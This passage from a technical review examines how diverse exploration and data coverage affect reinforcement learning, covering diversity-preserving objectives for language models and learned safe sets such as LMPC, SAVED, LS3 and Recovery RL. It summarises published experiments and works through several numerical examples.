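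Cohen and colleagues study how to divide n episodes among m approved policies so that the estimates for all candidates are about equally precise. The best division depends on candidates that do not exist yet, but they prove that an equal split has the best worst case. With 40 episodes and four policies, an equal split can differ from the ideal division by at most 60 episodes, summed across the policies, while giving all 40 to one policy can differ by 80. They also prove that the equal split gives the estimates the same average variance as choosing one policy at random. The worst-case guarantee applies to the division of episodes, so it only indirectly supports the claim that the estimates become more evenly precise.

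Cohen and colleagues compared Diverse Exploration with an otherwise identical method that deployed a single policy. Over 50 runs in a 4 × 4 grid world, Diverse Exploration had an average normalised return of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the single-policy method. It confirmed an optimal policy in an average of 16 rounds rather than 22, using 240 fewer episodes. It found an optimal policy in every run, while the single-policy method failed in five. The state-action pairs it collected also had higher entropy.

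The total return over training was about 12% higher in the grid world, 5% higher in MountainCar and 3% higher in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. In the last two tasks, each new policy was a mixture with 90% weight on an earlier one, which limited how much the policies could differ. The method wrongly approved policies less than 5% of the time. Diversity in behaviours therefore did not reduce total return in these tests, but Cohen and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink as policies approach the best possible performance. In their grid world, policies closer to that level were fewer and differed less.

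### Safe diversified policy search

Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, apply a similar idea to industrial control. Their agent learns offline, operates the system for a while, adds the new recordings to its dataset and learns again. In each round it builds a model of the system from the data, then uses simulated runs to train ten policies. One version of the training loss has three parts:

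$$L = -\text{reward} + \alpha_s \max(\delta - \ell,\, 0) - \alpha_d\, D_{\min}$$

The middle term keeps the policies near the data. The quantity ℓ is 1 for the most typical recorded action in a state and falls towards 0 for unusual ones. The penalty applies only when ℓ drops below the threshold δ. With a single action variable and δ at 0.5, for example, a policy could move about 1.2 standard deviations from the typical action without penalty.

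D_min is the distance between the trajectories of the two most similar policies. Najib and colleagues avoided the average distance because one extreme policy could raise it while the other nine stayed the same. They also trained one policy without the diversity term, using only reward and safety.

"Safe" here means close to past behaviour. Adding more varied actions to the dataset increases the standard deviation and so widens the permitted range, even if the new actions were harmful. When the effect of actions on the chosen variables is known, another version of the method keeps those variables within limits set by an expert.

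The researchers tested both versions on a simulator of industrial control problems. The table shows the cost of running the exempt policy, where lower is better:

| Round | Fixed limits, no diversity | Fixed limits, diversity | Near the data, no diversity | Near the data, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 216.5 | 216.5 | 234.0 | 234.0 |
| 1 | 203.5 | 204.3 | 199.8 | 198.7 |
| 2 | 194.0 | 190.6 | 197.4 | 197.0 |
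| 3 | 189.2 | 186.5 | 196.8 | 194.0 |
| 4 | 188.9 | 182.7 | – | – |

With fixed limits, diversity made performance slightly worse in the first round, by less than the standard error, and about 3% better in the fourth. The model's predictions also became more accurate, which Najib and colleagues attribute to more varied training data. When the policies had to stay near the data, the final difference was only 2.8, and the standard error without diversity was 15.2, so the benefit is uncertain. All ten policies operated the system to collect data, but the table reports performance only for the one that did not have to differ from the others, so it leaves out the performance lost by the other nine.

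### Better drivers, worse training data

An operator who logs data only from its best policy may save money now but train a worse agent later. *Learning to Control Autonomous Fleets from Observation via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schmidt, Gammelli and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a simulated fleet of self-driving taxis, using real trip records from three cities. The agent decides where to send empty taxis, and its reward is the operator's profit.

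They collected datasets from policies that earned roughly 75%, 90% and 100% as much as an expert, then trained an agent on each with the pessimistic algorithm CQL. Profits are in thousands of dollars:

| City | 75% policy → trained agent | 90% policy → trained agent | Expert policy → trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (Brooklyn) | 42.6 → 53.1 | 50.2 → 52.0 | 56.3 → 56.4 |
| Shenzhen | 45.8 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 59.7 | 62.0 → 61.9 |
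| San Francisco | 11.6 → 14.2 | 13.6 → 14.3 | 14.7 → 14.8 |

In New York and Shenzhen, an agent trained on data from the 75% policy did better than one trained on data from the 90% policy, though the margin in New York was small. The 75% policy was earlier in training and still tried a wider range of actions. CQL keeps an agent close to the recorded actions, so an agent trained on data from a narrow policy that is not yet expert can do little better than that policy. In San Francisco, the 90% policy still tried a fairly wide range of actions, and agents trained on either policy's data did about equally well.

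Expert data produced the best agent in every city where the training and test conditions matched. When Schmidt and colleagues moved the New York agents to four other cities, the agent trained on the 75% data beat the one trained on expert data in all four. In Shenzhen, for example, it earned 60.0, compared with 59.3 for the expert-data agent. Each difference was within the reported margins of error, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single result.

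Collecting varied data reduced task performance. In New York, the 75% policy earned about a quarter less than the expert while it was gathering data. Varied data also may not be useful, as when the ExORL robot arm explored outside its workspace.

### Loss of diversity in language models

The same problem has recently appeared in language models trained by reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state, and a correct answer earns a reward. Training makes successful answers more likely, so the model samples them more often and training reinforces them again. The model can end up using only a few strategies and stop trying others that would have solved different problems.

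One sign is falling entropy in the model's choice of the next token, the unit of text it produces at each step. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring. Some decline is healthy, because a model should become more confident in methods that work. *Long-MDR* (2026) therefore treats a fall as a problem only if it continues after the reward stops improving. The remedy is to return to an earlier copy of the model and resume training with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

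Average accuracy can hide the loss, so researchers also use *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at any k. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt scores 20% at k = 1 but over 99% at k = 32.

An entropy bonus may vary only the wording of answers. A bonus for unusual strategies adds a weighted diversity score to the reward, and its effect weakens as the model improves. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, show that a wrong answer gains probability under such a bonus only if its diversity score exceeds the average by at least p/c, where p is the model's accuracy and c is the weight. Diversity scores run from 0 to 1, so with c at 0.5, which *Set RL with Polychromic Objective versus Standard RL with Diversity Bonus* gives as the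 largest weight in earlier work, no wrong answer can gain probability once accuracy passes 50%.

*Set reinforcement learning* instead scores several answers together. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the average reward of a set by its diversity and use the result as a shared training signal for every member. In Poly-EPO, diversity is the number of distinct strategies divided by the number of answers. Sets of four answers might score as follows:

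| Set of four answers | Average reward | Diversity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, one strategy | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three correct with one strategy, one wrong with another | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Two correct, two wrong, four strategies | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All wrong, four strategies | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A wrong answer can gain probability if it adds a new strategy to a set that includes correct answers. The product prevents the model from ignoring reward entirely, but unlike DOMiNO, it sets no minimum reward. A set with two wrong answers scores twice as much as one with none.

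Hamid and colleagues tested the idea on small pretrained agents rather than full language models. In a grid world where the agent had to go to a named object, agents trained with the set objective succeeded in 80.2% of attempts, compared with 46.2% for PPO and 73.0% for REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. When the agents started in a different room, the rates fell to 60.6%, 21.1% and 41.3% respectively. On two of the five grid tasks, REINFORCE with an exploration bonus did slightly better than the set objective alone. In a separate task, outputting triangles from a hidden graph, the set objective scored lower than PPO for valid answers (77 against 84) but much higher for distinct valid answers (76 against 48).

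Orney and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, using a second model to group its answers by strategy. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20% on new problems. The model without reinforcement learning overtook the GRPO-trained model from as few as 32 attempts, even when GRPO included a diversity bonus.

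The number of distinct strategies among correct answers began to fall after about 200 training steps under GRPO but kept rising under Poly-EPO. The model that counted the strategies had also supplied Poly-EPO's diversity score, so some of that rise may reflect training towards that model's categories. The pass@k results do not have this weakness. A later method, *SPIRAL* (2026), also scores sets of answers but needs no separate measure of diversity.

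A model can also produce several answers in one response. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to do this, with a reward for each correct answer in the set. They compared it with a model trained to give one answer, which they sampled repeatedly:

| Task | Score for correct answers per set, single → multiple | Accuracy of one selected answer, single → multiple |
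|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.62 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.42 |
| Questions with missing information | 0.17 → 0.27 | 0.19 → 0.19 |
| Coding | 0.98 → 1.35 | 0.29 → 0.49 |

The multi-answer model's selected answer was the first one it listed. In medical diagnosis, this model found more of the plausible conditions, but its first diagnosis was less often correct. The drop may come from asking for three diagnoses rather than from the training, because the single-answer model also scored 0.42 when Puri and colleagues asked it for three. In coding there was no trade-off, since the multi-answer model's first program was more often correct and the model used less than half as many tokens.

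## How are safe sets learned from past behaviour?

A safe reinforcement learning agent often has to infer which states are safe from a record of earlier runs alone. If those runs are too alike, the inferred safe set can be too small, which keeps the agent from finding better ways to do the task, or too large, which admits dangerous states. Which error is more likely depends on how the method treats the gaps between recorded states.

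### Learning model predictive control

The task-completion safe set comes from control engineering. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2017) considers a machine that repeats a task from the same starting state and should do it more efficiently each time. The method builds on *model predictive control*, in which a controller uses a model of the machine to plan a few steps ahead, takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again. Short plans can be dangerous because, for example, a racing car whose controller plans only two seconds ahead may still be accelerating when it is too late to slow down for a bend.

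Rosolia and Borrelli avoid this by making every plan end in a state from which the machine can finish the task:

1. Store every state from the successful runs, along with its *cost-to-go*, the total cost from that state to the end of the run.
2. Take the *convex hull* of the stored states, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.
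3. Estimate the cost-to-go anywhere in the hull as a weighted average of the stored costs. If several mixtures of stored states give the same point, use the cheapest.
4. At each step of a new run, find the cheapest plan that obeys the constraints and ends inside the hull.
5. If the run succeeds, add its states to the store.

The planning problem in step 4 is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} h(x_k,u_k) + P(x_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_N \in \mathcal{CS}$$

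Here x is the state, u is the action, h is the cost of one step and P is the estimated cost-to-go. The last planned state must lie in the hull, 𝒞𝒮, and every planned state and action must be permitted. The system is *linear*, which means that taking action u in state x leads to the state Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices.

The hull is *control invariant*: from any state in it, some permitted action keeps the system inside. To see why, write a state in the hull as a weighted average of stored states, x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, and apply the same weights to the recorded actions, u = Σ λᵢuᵢ. Because the system is linear,

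$$Ax + Bu = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(Ax_i + Bu_i) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, x_i^{+}$$

where xᵢ⁺ is the state that followed xᵢ in the recording. The next state is therefore also an average of stored states, which puts it in the hull. If the constraints are convex, meaning that any average of permitted values is also permitted, the averaged states and actions obey them too.

Suppose the point robot's goal is at (0, 0), each action is added to its position, and it can move at most 1 along each axis per step. It has made one run, from (2, 0) to (1, 1) to the goal, with actions (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). It is now at (1.5, 0.5), halfway between the first two states. The average of the two actions is (−1, 0), which takes it to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between (1, 1) and the goal.

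If the cost of each step is the squared distance from the goal plus the squared length of the action, the recorded cost-to-go is 10 from (2, 0) and 4 from (1, 1), so the estimate for (1.5, 0.5) is the average, 7. Following the averaged actions to the goal would give a total cost of 4.5. When the step cost is convex, the estimate is never lower than the cost the controller can achieve.

The hull can only grow, because each successful run adds states and none are removed, so the controller can always fall back on what worked before. Rosolia and Borrelli prove that every later run obeys the constraints and that the cost never rises from one run to the next. Rosolia, Lian and colleagues add in *On the Optimality and Convergence Properties of the Iterative Learning Model Predictive Controller* (2020) that the cost keeps falling until the controller reaches the best possible run, provided that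 a technical condition, which users can check, holds.

The guarantee requires only one initial successful run, so varied data are not essential here. The controller can predict the consequences of untried actions because it has an exact model, which most reinforcement learning agents lack.

### How new states change the hull

The robot's three stored states, (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), form a triangle with an area of 1. Adding (1.5, 0.3) from another successful run does not change the triangle, because the point is inside it. Adding (0, 2) doubles the area to 2. A thousand new states inside the hull would raise a count such as SACo, but the hull grows only when a new state falls outside it.

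Interior states can still improve the cost estimate. The three original states give an estimate of 7.2 at (1.5, 0.3). If the new run reached the goal from there at a cost of 4, the estimate would drop to 4.

Suppose there is an obstacle at (0.5, 1). It was outside the original triangle but is inside the larger one, even though no run touched it. The more diverse behaviours have therefore made the safe set too large. The hull is wrong here because the free space around an obstacle is not convex. If one run swerves left around a block and another swerves right, the average of their paths hits the block.

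An earlier version of the method avoids averaging by requiring each plan to end exactly at a stored state. It works for nonlinear systems, but it solves a much harder optimisation problem, even for linear ones. Rosolia and Borrelli report that using the hull reduces computation by several orders of magnitude.

### SAVED: staying near past successes

*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) adapts the idea to robots with unknown, nonlinear dynamics. It keeps the rule that plans must end in the safe set, but replaces the hull with a distance test that counts a state as safe if it is within a distance α of any stored state from a successful run.

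The earlier example shows why α can be hard to choose. With stored states (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), the obstacle at (0.5, 1) is 0.5 from the nearest stored state and the harmless point (1.5, 0.5) is about 0.71 from its nearest, so any α large enough to include the harmless point also includes the obstacle. Adding (1.5, 0.3), which did not enlarge the hull, puts a stored state 0.2 from the harmless point, so an α of 0.4 includes that point and excludes the obstacle. This kind of safe set needs data throughout the region the agent will use, not just at the edges.

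SAVED needs successful demonstrations that break no constraints, though they can be slow, and a rule from the user that identifies unsafe states. It learns a model of the dynamics and a value function, then simulates each candidate plan several times. It rejects a plan if any simulation ends outside the safe set or if too many break a constraint. The constraint check gives some protection when α is too large, but it depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

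On a navigation task with a large obstacle, a small α left the agent barely able to explore. It had trouble discovering the region near the goal, and its model of the dynamics remained poor. With a large α, training was unstable at first because the agent explored unsafe regions.

The set also ignores the order of states within a run. When a surgical robot had to trace a figure of eight, SAVED found a shortcut where the path crosses itself. The researchers had to split the path into two parts and train on each separately.

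Thananjeyan and colleagues tested how much the number and quality of demonstrations mattered:

- **Number.** On the obstacle task, SAVED sometimes succeeded with 10 demonstrations and could complete the task well with 20. More demonstrations made training steadier.
- **Quality.** On a task without obstacles, it learned about equally well from demonstrations with average costs of 77.82 and 117.56. In both cases, its cost fell below 30 within ten training runs. On the obstacle task, it learned a good controller even when the demonstrations cost five times as much as the final behaviour, although its value function was sometimes unstable. It broke no constraints in the quality tests on that task.

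Each test used only three training runs per setting. The demonstrations on these tasks came from a hand-tuned controller with added noise, so adding more mostly produced similar runs. The tests suggest that a safe learner can start from a few slow demonstrations, but they do not show how it would respond to a wider range of routes.

SAVED also learned to speed up part of a surgical knot-tying task on a physical robot, in about an hour and starting from 100 demonstrations. It occasionally broke constraints during training, but succeeded in more than 75% of its first 50 attempts. After training, it tied the knot in all 20 trials, averaging 21.9 steps compared with 34 in the demonstrations.

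### LS3: a classifier for images

The distance test works poorly for camera images, because pixel distances are a poor measure of how similar two states are, and it slows down as more states are stored. In LS3, Wilcox and colleagues compress each image into 32 numbers and train a neural network to predict whether a state belongs to the task-completion safe set.

A simple classifier would label states from successful runs as 1 and all others as 0. This is unfair to a run that passes through a good state and fails later for another reason. LS3 therefore uses a recursive target:

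$$f(s_t) \leftarrow \max\big(\mathbf{1}[s_t \in \mathcal D_{\text{success}}],\; \gamma_S\, f(s_{t+1})\big)$$

The indicator **1** is 1 if the state came from a successful run, and γ_S is a discount factor. A state from a failed run can therefore score highly if it leads to a high-scoring state. With γ_S at 0.9, the value used for the pushing task described below, the state just before one that scores 1 gets a target of 0.9, and the two states before that get 0.81 and 0.73. With a threshold of 0.8, the set includes states up to two steps before the known success.

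Like the Bellman update, this target can pass overestimates back to earlier states.

At each step, LS3 solves a planning problem over H future actions:

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{H-1} f_G(z_{t+i}) + V(z_{t+H})\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(z_{t+H} \in \mathcal S) \ge 1-\delta_S, \quad \Pr(z_{t+i} \in \mathcal C) \le \delta_C$$

The first constraint makes the plan end in the safe set 𝒮, and the second limits the risk of entering the unsafe set 𝒞 at each planned step. The compressed state is z, f_G is a classifier that recognises the goal, and V is the value function. Plans cover three or five steps. The agent can leave the safe set as long as it has a plan to return, but it need not carry out that plan because it replans at every step.

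Two practical choices weaken the protection. First, Wilcox and colleagues set δ_C at 0.2, so a plan can pass the test with an estimated one-in-five chance of a violation at a given step. Second, if no candidate plan ends in the safe set, LS3 lowers the classifier's threshold by a fifth and searches again. On most tasks the threshold starts at 0.8, so it drops to 0.64 and then to about 0.51. Where the data have a gap, the agent can therefore act on a much looser definition of safety.

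LS3 needs both successful runs and other data to contrast with them:

| Task | Successful runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a point around an obstacle | 50 | 50 with violations |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 50 | 50 with violations, 100 short random runs |
| Pushing three blocks in turn | 500 | 300 random or with violations |
| Routing a cable with a surgical robot | 420 | 150 random |

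If the successful runs all follow one route, the classifier may reject other good routes, which makes the safe set too small. If the contrasting runs miss a dangerous area, nothing in training corrects a high score there, so the set may be too large. In the navigation task, every successful demonstration went north for 20 steps, east for 40, then directly to the goal. The runs with violations started from random points, so they covered more of the arena.

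To test whether the safe set helped, Wilcox and colleagues removed the requirement that plans end in it. The table shows averages over all training episodes and ten random seeds:

| Task | Success without safe set | Success with safe set | Violations without safe set | Violations with safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 81.8% | 98.8% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Reaching | 73.6% | 87.0% | 24.7% | 10.2% |
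| Pushing | 36.6% | 64.8% | 12.2% | 10.7% |

The safe set increased success on every task and clearly reduced violations on the first two. On the pushing task, the reduction in violations was smaller than the standard error. Using the simpler classifier instead of the recursive target led to much worse performance on pushing but made little difference in navigation.

LS3 violated constraints more often on the pushing task than some weaker learners. A standard agent that started from demonstrations and was penalised for each violation had a violation rate of 3.3% and a success rate of 42.5%. With Recovery RL added, the rates were 5.4% and 46.6%. Wilcox and colleagues attribute LS3's higher violation rate to the weaker learners completing the task less often and so spending less time near dangerous states.

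That explanation seems incomplete, because LS3 was less safe on this task even after allowing for its greater success. For every 100 successes, it had about 17 violations, compared with 8 for the standard agent and 12 for the version with Recovery RL. A task-completion safe set directs the agent towards states from which it has succeeded before, but in a delicate task those states may be close to dangerous ones.

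### Recovery RL: predicting danger

Recovery RL uses a risk-based safe set, so it learns where violations happen rather than where the task succeeds. Thananjeyan and colleagues train a *safety critic*, a value function for danger, with a version of the Bellman equation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

The cost c is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. In one navigation task, the discount factor γ_risk was 0.8 and the risk threshold ε was 0.3. If a collision is certain to happen, the risk is 0.8 one step before it, about 0.33 five steps before and 0.26 six steps before. An accurate critic's risk estimate would therefore first exceed the threshold five steps before the collision.

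The agent has two policies. The *task policy* pursues the reward and proposes an action at each step. If the critic's risk estimate for that action is above the threshold, a *recovery policy*, trained to reduce the predicted risk, acts instead. Even then, the task policy's training data pair the action it proposed with the actual outcome. Without this relabelling, the task policy did not learn which proposals led to an intervention, and it rarely completed the task.

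Recovery RL needs examples of constraint violations before it starts, but these do not have to come from attempts at the task. Thananjeyan and colleagues recommend data that cover different ways of violating the constraints. For the navigation tasks, they started the robot in many places and drove it towards the nearest obstacle.

If the data contain no collisions with a particular obstacle, the critic may underestimate the risk there and make the safe set too large. If every recorded approach to an obstacle ends in a collision, the critic may instead treat the whole approach as dangerous, because the data contain no examples of the robot turning away in time. The researchers train two critics and use the higher estimate, which favours caution, but both critics learn from the same data and can make the same error.

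One test varied the amount of data given to Recovery RL, which controlled a simulated gripper that had to lift one block without toppling the others. The full dataset had 20,000 transitions, of which only 363 contained unsafe states. Recovery RL did well with as few as 1,000 transitions and much worse with fewer. If the proportion of unsafe states stayed the same, 1,000 transitions would contain only about 18. The test did not vary the kinds of violation, so it does not show whether a small but varied dataset would work better than a large, repetitive one. Removing the initial training, in which the robot learned about danger before acting, hurt performance far more than stopping later updates to the critic and recovery policy.

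Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when each violation occurred. If it was not, the critic had failed to detect the danger.

| Task | Share of violations with the recovery policy in control |
|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 95–98% |
| Maze, from the robot's position | 83–86% |
| Maze, from images | 58–72% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 27–55% |
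| Avoiding obstacles with a physical robot, from images | 0% |

The ranges cover two types of recovery policy, except on the physical robot, where the researchers tested only one. In the first two tasks, the critic usually detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. On the physical robot, the critic missed the danger every time. The table may overstate the critic's accuracy, because it counts alarms that came too late as failures of the recovery policy.

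Recovery RL nevertheless balanced success and safety better than the alternatives in the study. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the physical robot. It did not show the same benefit on LS3's image-based tasks, where adding it to the standard agent barely changed the violation rate in reaching (from 14.6% to 14.2%) and increased the rate in pushing.

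### Invariant sets with guarantees from data

SAVED, LS3 and Recovery RL handle complex robots but cannot prove that their learned sets are safe. Other research tries to restore the guarantee of the convex hull without an exact model. *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) considers every model in a chosen class that could have produced the noisy measurements. It looks for a set that is invariant under all of these models, using the most extreme ones as worst cases.

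Such a method can prove more when the recorded actions are more varied. Suppose a system follows x′ = ax + bu, with a and b unknown, and the recorded controller always chose u = −x/2. Every step then satisfies x′ = (a − b/2)x, so the data determine only a − b/2. The pairs a = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, b = 3 both give 0.5 and fit equally well, but they predict different results for any other action. More recordings of the same controller would not distinguish the two pairs, but a few steps with different actions would.

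*Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets* (2026) computes invariant sets from measured data without first identifying a model. It builds on Willems' fundamental lemma, under which a single recording of a linear system can replace a model if the inputs vary enough. The method also covers systems whose full state is not measured during operation, by combining a set for the true state with a set for the error in estimating it.

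Randomness often makes it impossible to guarantee that a reinforcement learning agent will stay safe forever. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues therefore look for a set of states in which the agent can stay for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε (*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, 2026). They start with all the states the designer permits and use the data to estimate how likely each action is to keep the agent in the set. They then remove states where no action is safe enough, and repeat the calculation until the set stops shrinking.

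The method deliberately underestimates safety where data are sparse. For one step, the cautious estimate is

$$\hat p(s,a) - \beta\,\sigma(s,a), \qquad \sigma(s,a) = \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top V^{-1} \phi(s,a)}$$

Here p̂ is the estimated probability of staying in the set, and φ lists the features of the state and action. The matrix V summarises the features of the recorded transitions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest case, each state-action pair has its own feature, and σ is 1/√(n + 1) for a pair that appears n times in the data.

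Suppose β is 1, ε is 0.05 and every recorded use of an action kept the agent in the set. After 100 uses, the cautious estimate is about 0.89, which is too low. The action passes only after about 440 uses. An action missing from the data cannot pass. If a state has no other safe action, it leaves the set, and states that depend on reaching it may leave too. A gap in coverage therefore makes the set smaller, whereas in LS3 or Recovery RL it can make the set too large.

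With shared features, one transition also provides evidence about similar state-action pairs, so the agent does not need hundreds of examples of each. But the guarantee then holds only if the features, which the designer must choose in advance, describe the system's behaviour correctly. The guarantee also requires separate data for building and checking the set. A set chosen because it looked safe in one dataset may have looked safe only by chance, so Hashimoto and colleagues test it on new, independently collected data before using it.

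They tried the method on a modified version of MountainCar, using the set to block unsafe actions during training. The agent started with a small set already known to be safe. The table shows results from 30 runs with each of two learning algorithms:

| Algorithm | Runs with no violations, unprotected → protected | Runs that reached the goal, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 → 30 | 23 → 28 |
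| SARSA | 9 → 30 | 23 → 20 |

SARSA, which learns the values of the policy it is following, reached the goal less often with protection. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the safe set ruled out some of the fast movements the car needs to climb the hill. They tuned the penalty for the experiment instead of deriving it from the theory, so the perfect safety record is encouraging on a small task but does not test the formal guarantee.

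A guarantee based on data can also fail when conditions change. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) studies *reachable sets*, which describe where a system might go rather than where it can safely stay. One test compared two methods for predicting sets that should contain 95% of trajectories. The test trajectories started at a corner of the permitted starting region and stayed near the edge of the predicted sets, where one method had little calibration data. Of 40 trajectories, 26 left that method's sets. None left the other method's sets, which were larger and designed to remain valid when the starting states or the controller changed.

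## What happened when demonstrations for a safe learner were made more varied?

Quessy and colleagues tested how demonstrations affect the safe set that an agent learns. Their agent was based on LS3, which makes every plan end in a learned task-completion safe set. They changed the number of demonstrations in one experiment and the source of the demonstrations in another. More varied demonstrations led to a larger safe set but slower early learning. It is unclear whether the variety caused these effects or whether the larger set was actually safe. The paper appeared in January 2025 but first went to a conference in 2023, so the experiments are probably older than the publication date suggests.

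### Too few demonstrations

The first experiment used three navigation tasks. The agent earned no reward on one task when it started with fewer than 125 demonstrations, and it needed at least 50 on another. On the third, it failed with every number of demonstrations that Quessy and colleagues tried.

With few demonstrations, the agent often fails in its first online episodes, and the states it visited enter the training data as examples of states outside the safe set. Successful demonstrations also passed through many of these states. The classifier lowers its scores for them, so the safe set shrinks and fewer plans end inside it. Eventually the agent stays near its starting position. Every episode it spends there counts as another failure and adds no new route to the goal, so the safe set does not recover.

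A simplified calculation shows why more demonstrations help. If every run passed through the same state just after the start, a classifier trained equally on all the runs would give that state a score close to the share of runs that succeeded. With 25 successful demonstrations and 10 failures, the score would be 25/35, or about 0.71, below the threshold of 0.8 that LS3 starts with on most tasks. With 125 successful demonstrations, it would take 32 failures to bring the score below 0.8.

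LS3 has two features that might prevent the collapse, but neither is reliable. Its recursive target gives a state from a failed run some credit if the next state looks safe. However, Wilcox and colleagues set the discount factor for this credit to 0.3 in their navigation task, which caps the target for such a state at 0.3. LS3 also lowers its threshold when no plan ends in the safe set, but a lower threshold may just admit plans that stay near the start.

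### Optimistic forgetting

Quessy and colleagues propose *optimistic forgetting*, a remedy that drops failed online episodes from the training data. In the simplified example, dropping the 10 failures returns the score to 1, so the agent can try the route again. With this method, the agent learned from 25 demonstrations on the task that had required 125. The paper's text and pseudocode differ on when to drop an episode, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between them.

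Forgetting might also lead an agent to repeat its collisions. A collision shows where an obstacle is, while running out of time reveals little about danger. Quessy and colleagues report that the agent needs fewer demonstrations to complete the task, but they give no violation rates, so the effect on safety is unknown.

The threshold of 125 is also hard to reconcile with earlier results. Wilcox and colleagues trained LS3 on a similar navigation task, apparently with the same controllers, using only 50 successful runs and 50 with violations. Across ten random seeds, LS3 reached the goal in nearly every training episode. The number of demonstrations an agent needs may therefore depend heavily on the implementation. In their block-pushing experiments, for example, LS3 could complete the task after offline training only if the safe-set threshold was high enough. Long plans took the agent too far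 from the safe set, while one-step plans eventually stopped it from finding better behaviour.

Giving an agent more demonstrations also did not reliably lower its safety cost in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026). The agent observes rewards but not safety costs. A classifier estimates how likely each state is to be one of the demonstrated states, which are all safe. If a state looks unfamiliar, the agent limits the value of acting there to an estimate taken from the nearest demonstrated state.

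### State-marginal matching

For the second experiment, Quessy and colleagues needed varied demonstrations that did not come from a hand-written controller. They used *state-marginal matching*, which trains a policy to visit states in chosen proportions. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, begin with a target distribution p\*(s), which gives the desired share of time in each state. They then look for the policy whose own distribution of visits, ρ_π(s), is closest to it:

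$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\big[\log p^*(s) - \log \rho_\pi(s)\big]$$

The expression in brackets works as a reward that is positive in states the agent visits less often than the target and negative in states it visits more often. Suppose the arena has four regions and the target is to spend a quarter of the time in each. If the robot spends 70% of its time in the starting region and 10% in each of the others, the reward is log(0.25/0.7), about −1.03, in the starting region and log(0.25/0.1), about 0.92, elsewhere. When the target is the same for every state, the method maximises the entropy of the states visited.

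Because the reward depends on the policy, it changes as the policy learns. An agent that always responds to its latest visits can therefore oscillate, and in a small grid world Lee and colleagues saw theirs alternate between the left and right halves. They prevent this by estimating the distribution of visits from all earlier policies' data. The finished explorer also picks one of those policies at random for each episode, so it covers the states they covered between them.

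The method can also train several skills. The reward for skill z is

$$r_z(s) = \log p^*(s) - \log \rho_{\pi_z}(s) + \log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

The p\* term rewards the agent for visiting states that are likely under the target, and the ρ term penalises it for returning to states where the current skill has already spent much of its time. The rest is the mutual-information bonus for states that reveal which skill is running. Skills that are easy to tell apart but barely move lose reward for staying in the same states.

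In Lee and colleagues' tests with a simulated gripper, agents trained by state-marginal matching had a 20% higher success rate in finding unknown goals than the next best exploration method. They also matched that method's performance with a quarter as many episodes. Using more skills, up to four, sped up the search, but by less when the agent also averaged over its past policies.

A designer can mark states as dangerous by giving them a low probability in the target distribution. Lee and colleagues did this for states in which a block had fallen off the table. They also show that a reward r(s) can be turned into a target by making p\*(s) proportional to exp(r(s)). A penalty of 5 then makes a state about 150 times less likely in the target than an otherwise identical state without the penalty. A low target probability discourages the agent from entering dangerous states but does not forbid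 them.

### Controllers, skills and a mixture

Quessy and colleagues trained a policy with four skills on an intrinsic reward of this kind, meaning one that comes from the agent's own pattern of visits rather than from the task. They added a penalty and a bonus for the goal. The reward formula as printed grows with distance from the goal, which is the opposite of what a goal bonus should do and is probably a misprint. The data collection then worked as follows:

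1. Train the four skills on the combined reward.
2. Run the trained skills and record their trajectories.
3. Take 100 runs that reached the goal and 100 that violated the constraint.
4. Train the safe learner offline on these 200 demonstrations, then let it continue learning online.

They compared this dataset with 200 demonstrations from hand-written controllers and with 200 from a mixture of the two sources. In all three datasets, half the runs reached the goal and half violated the constraint, so neither the number of demonstrations nor the share of failures can explain the differences in the results.

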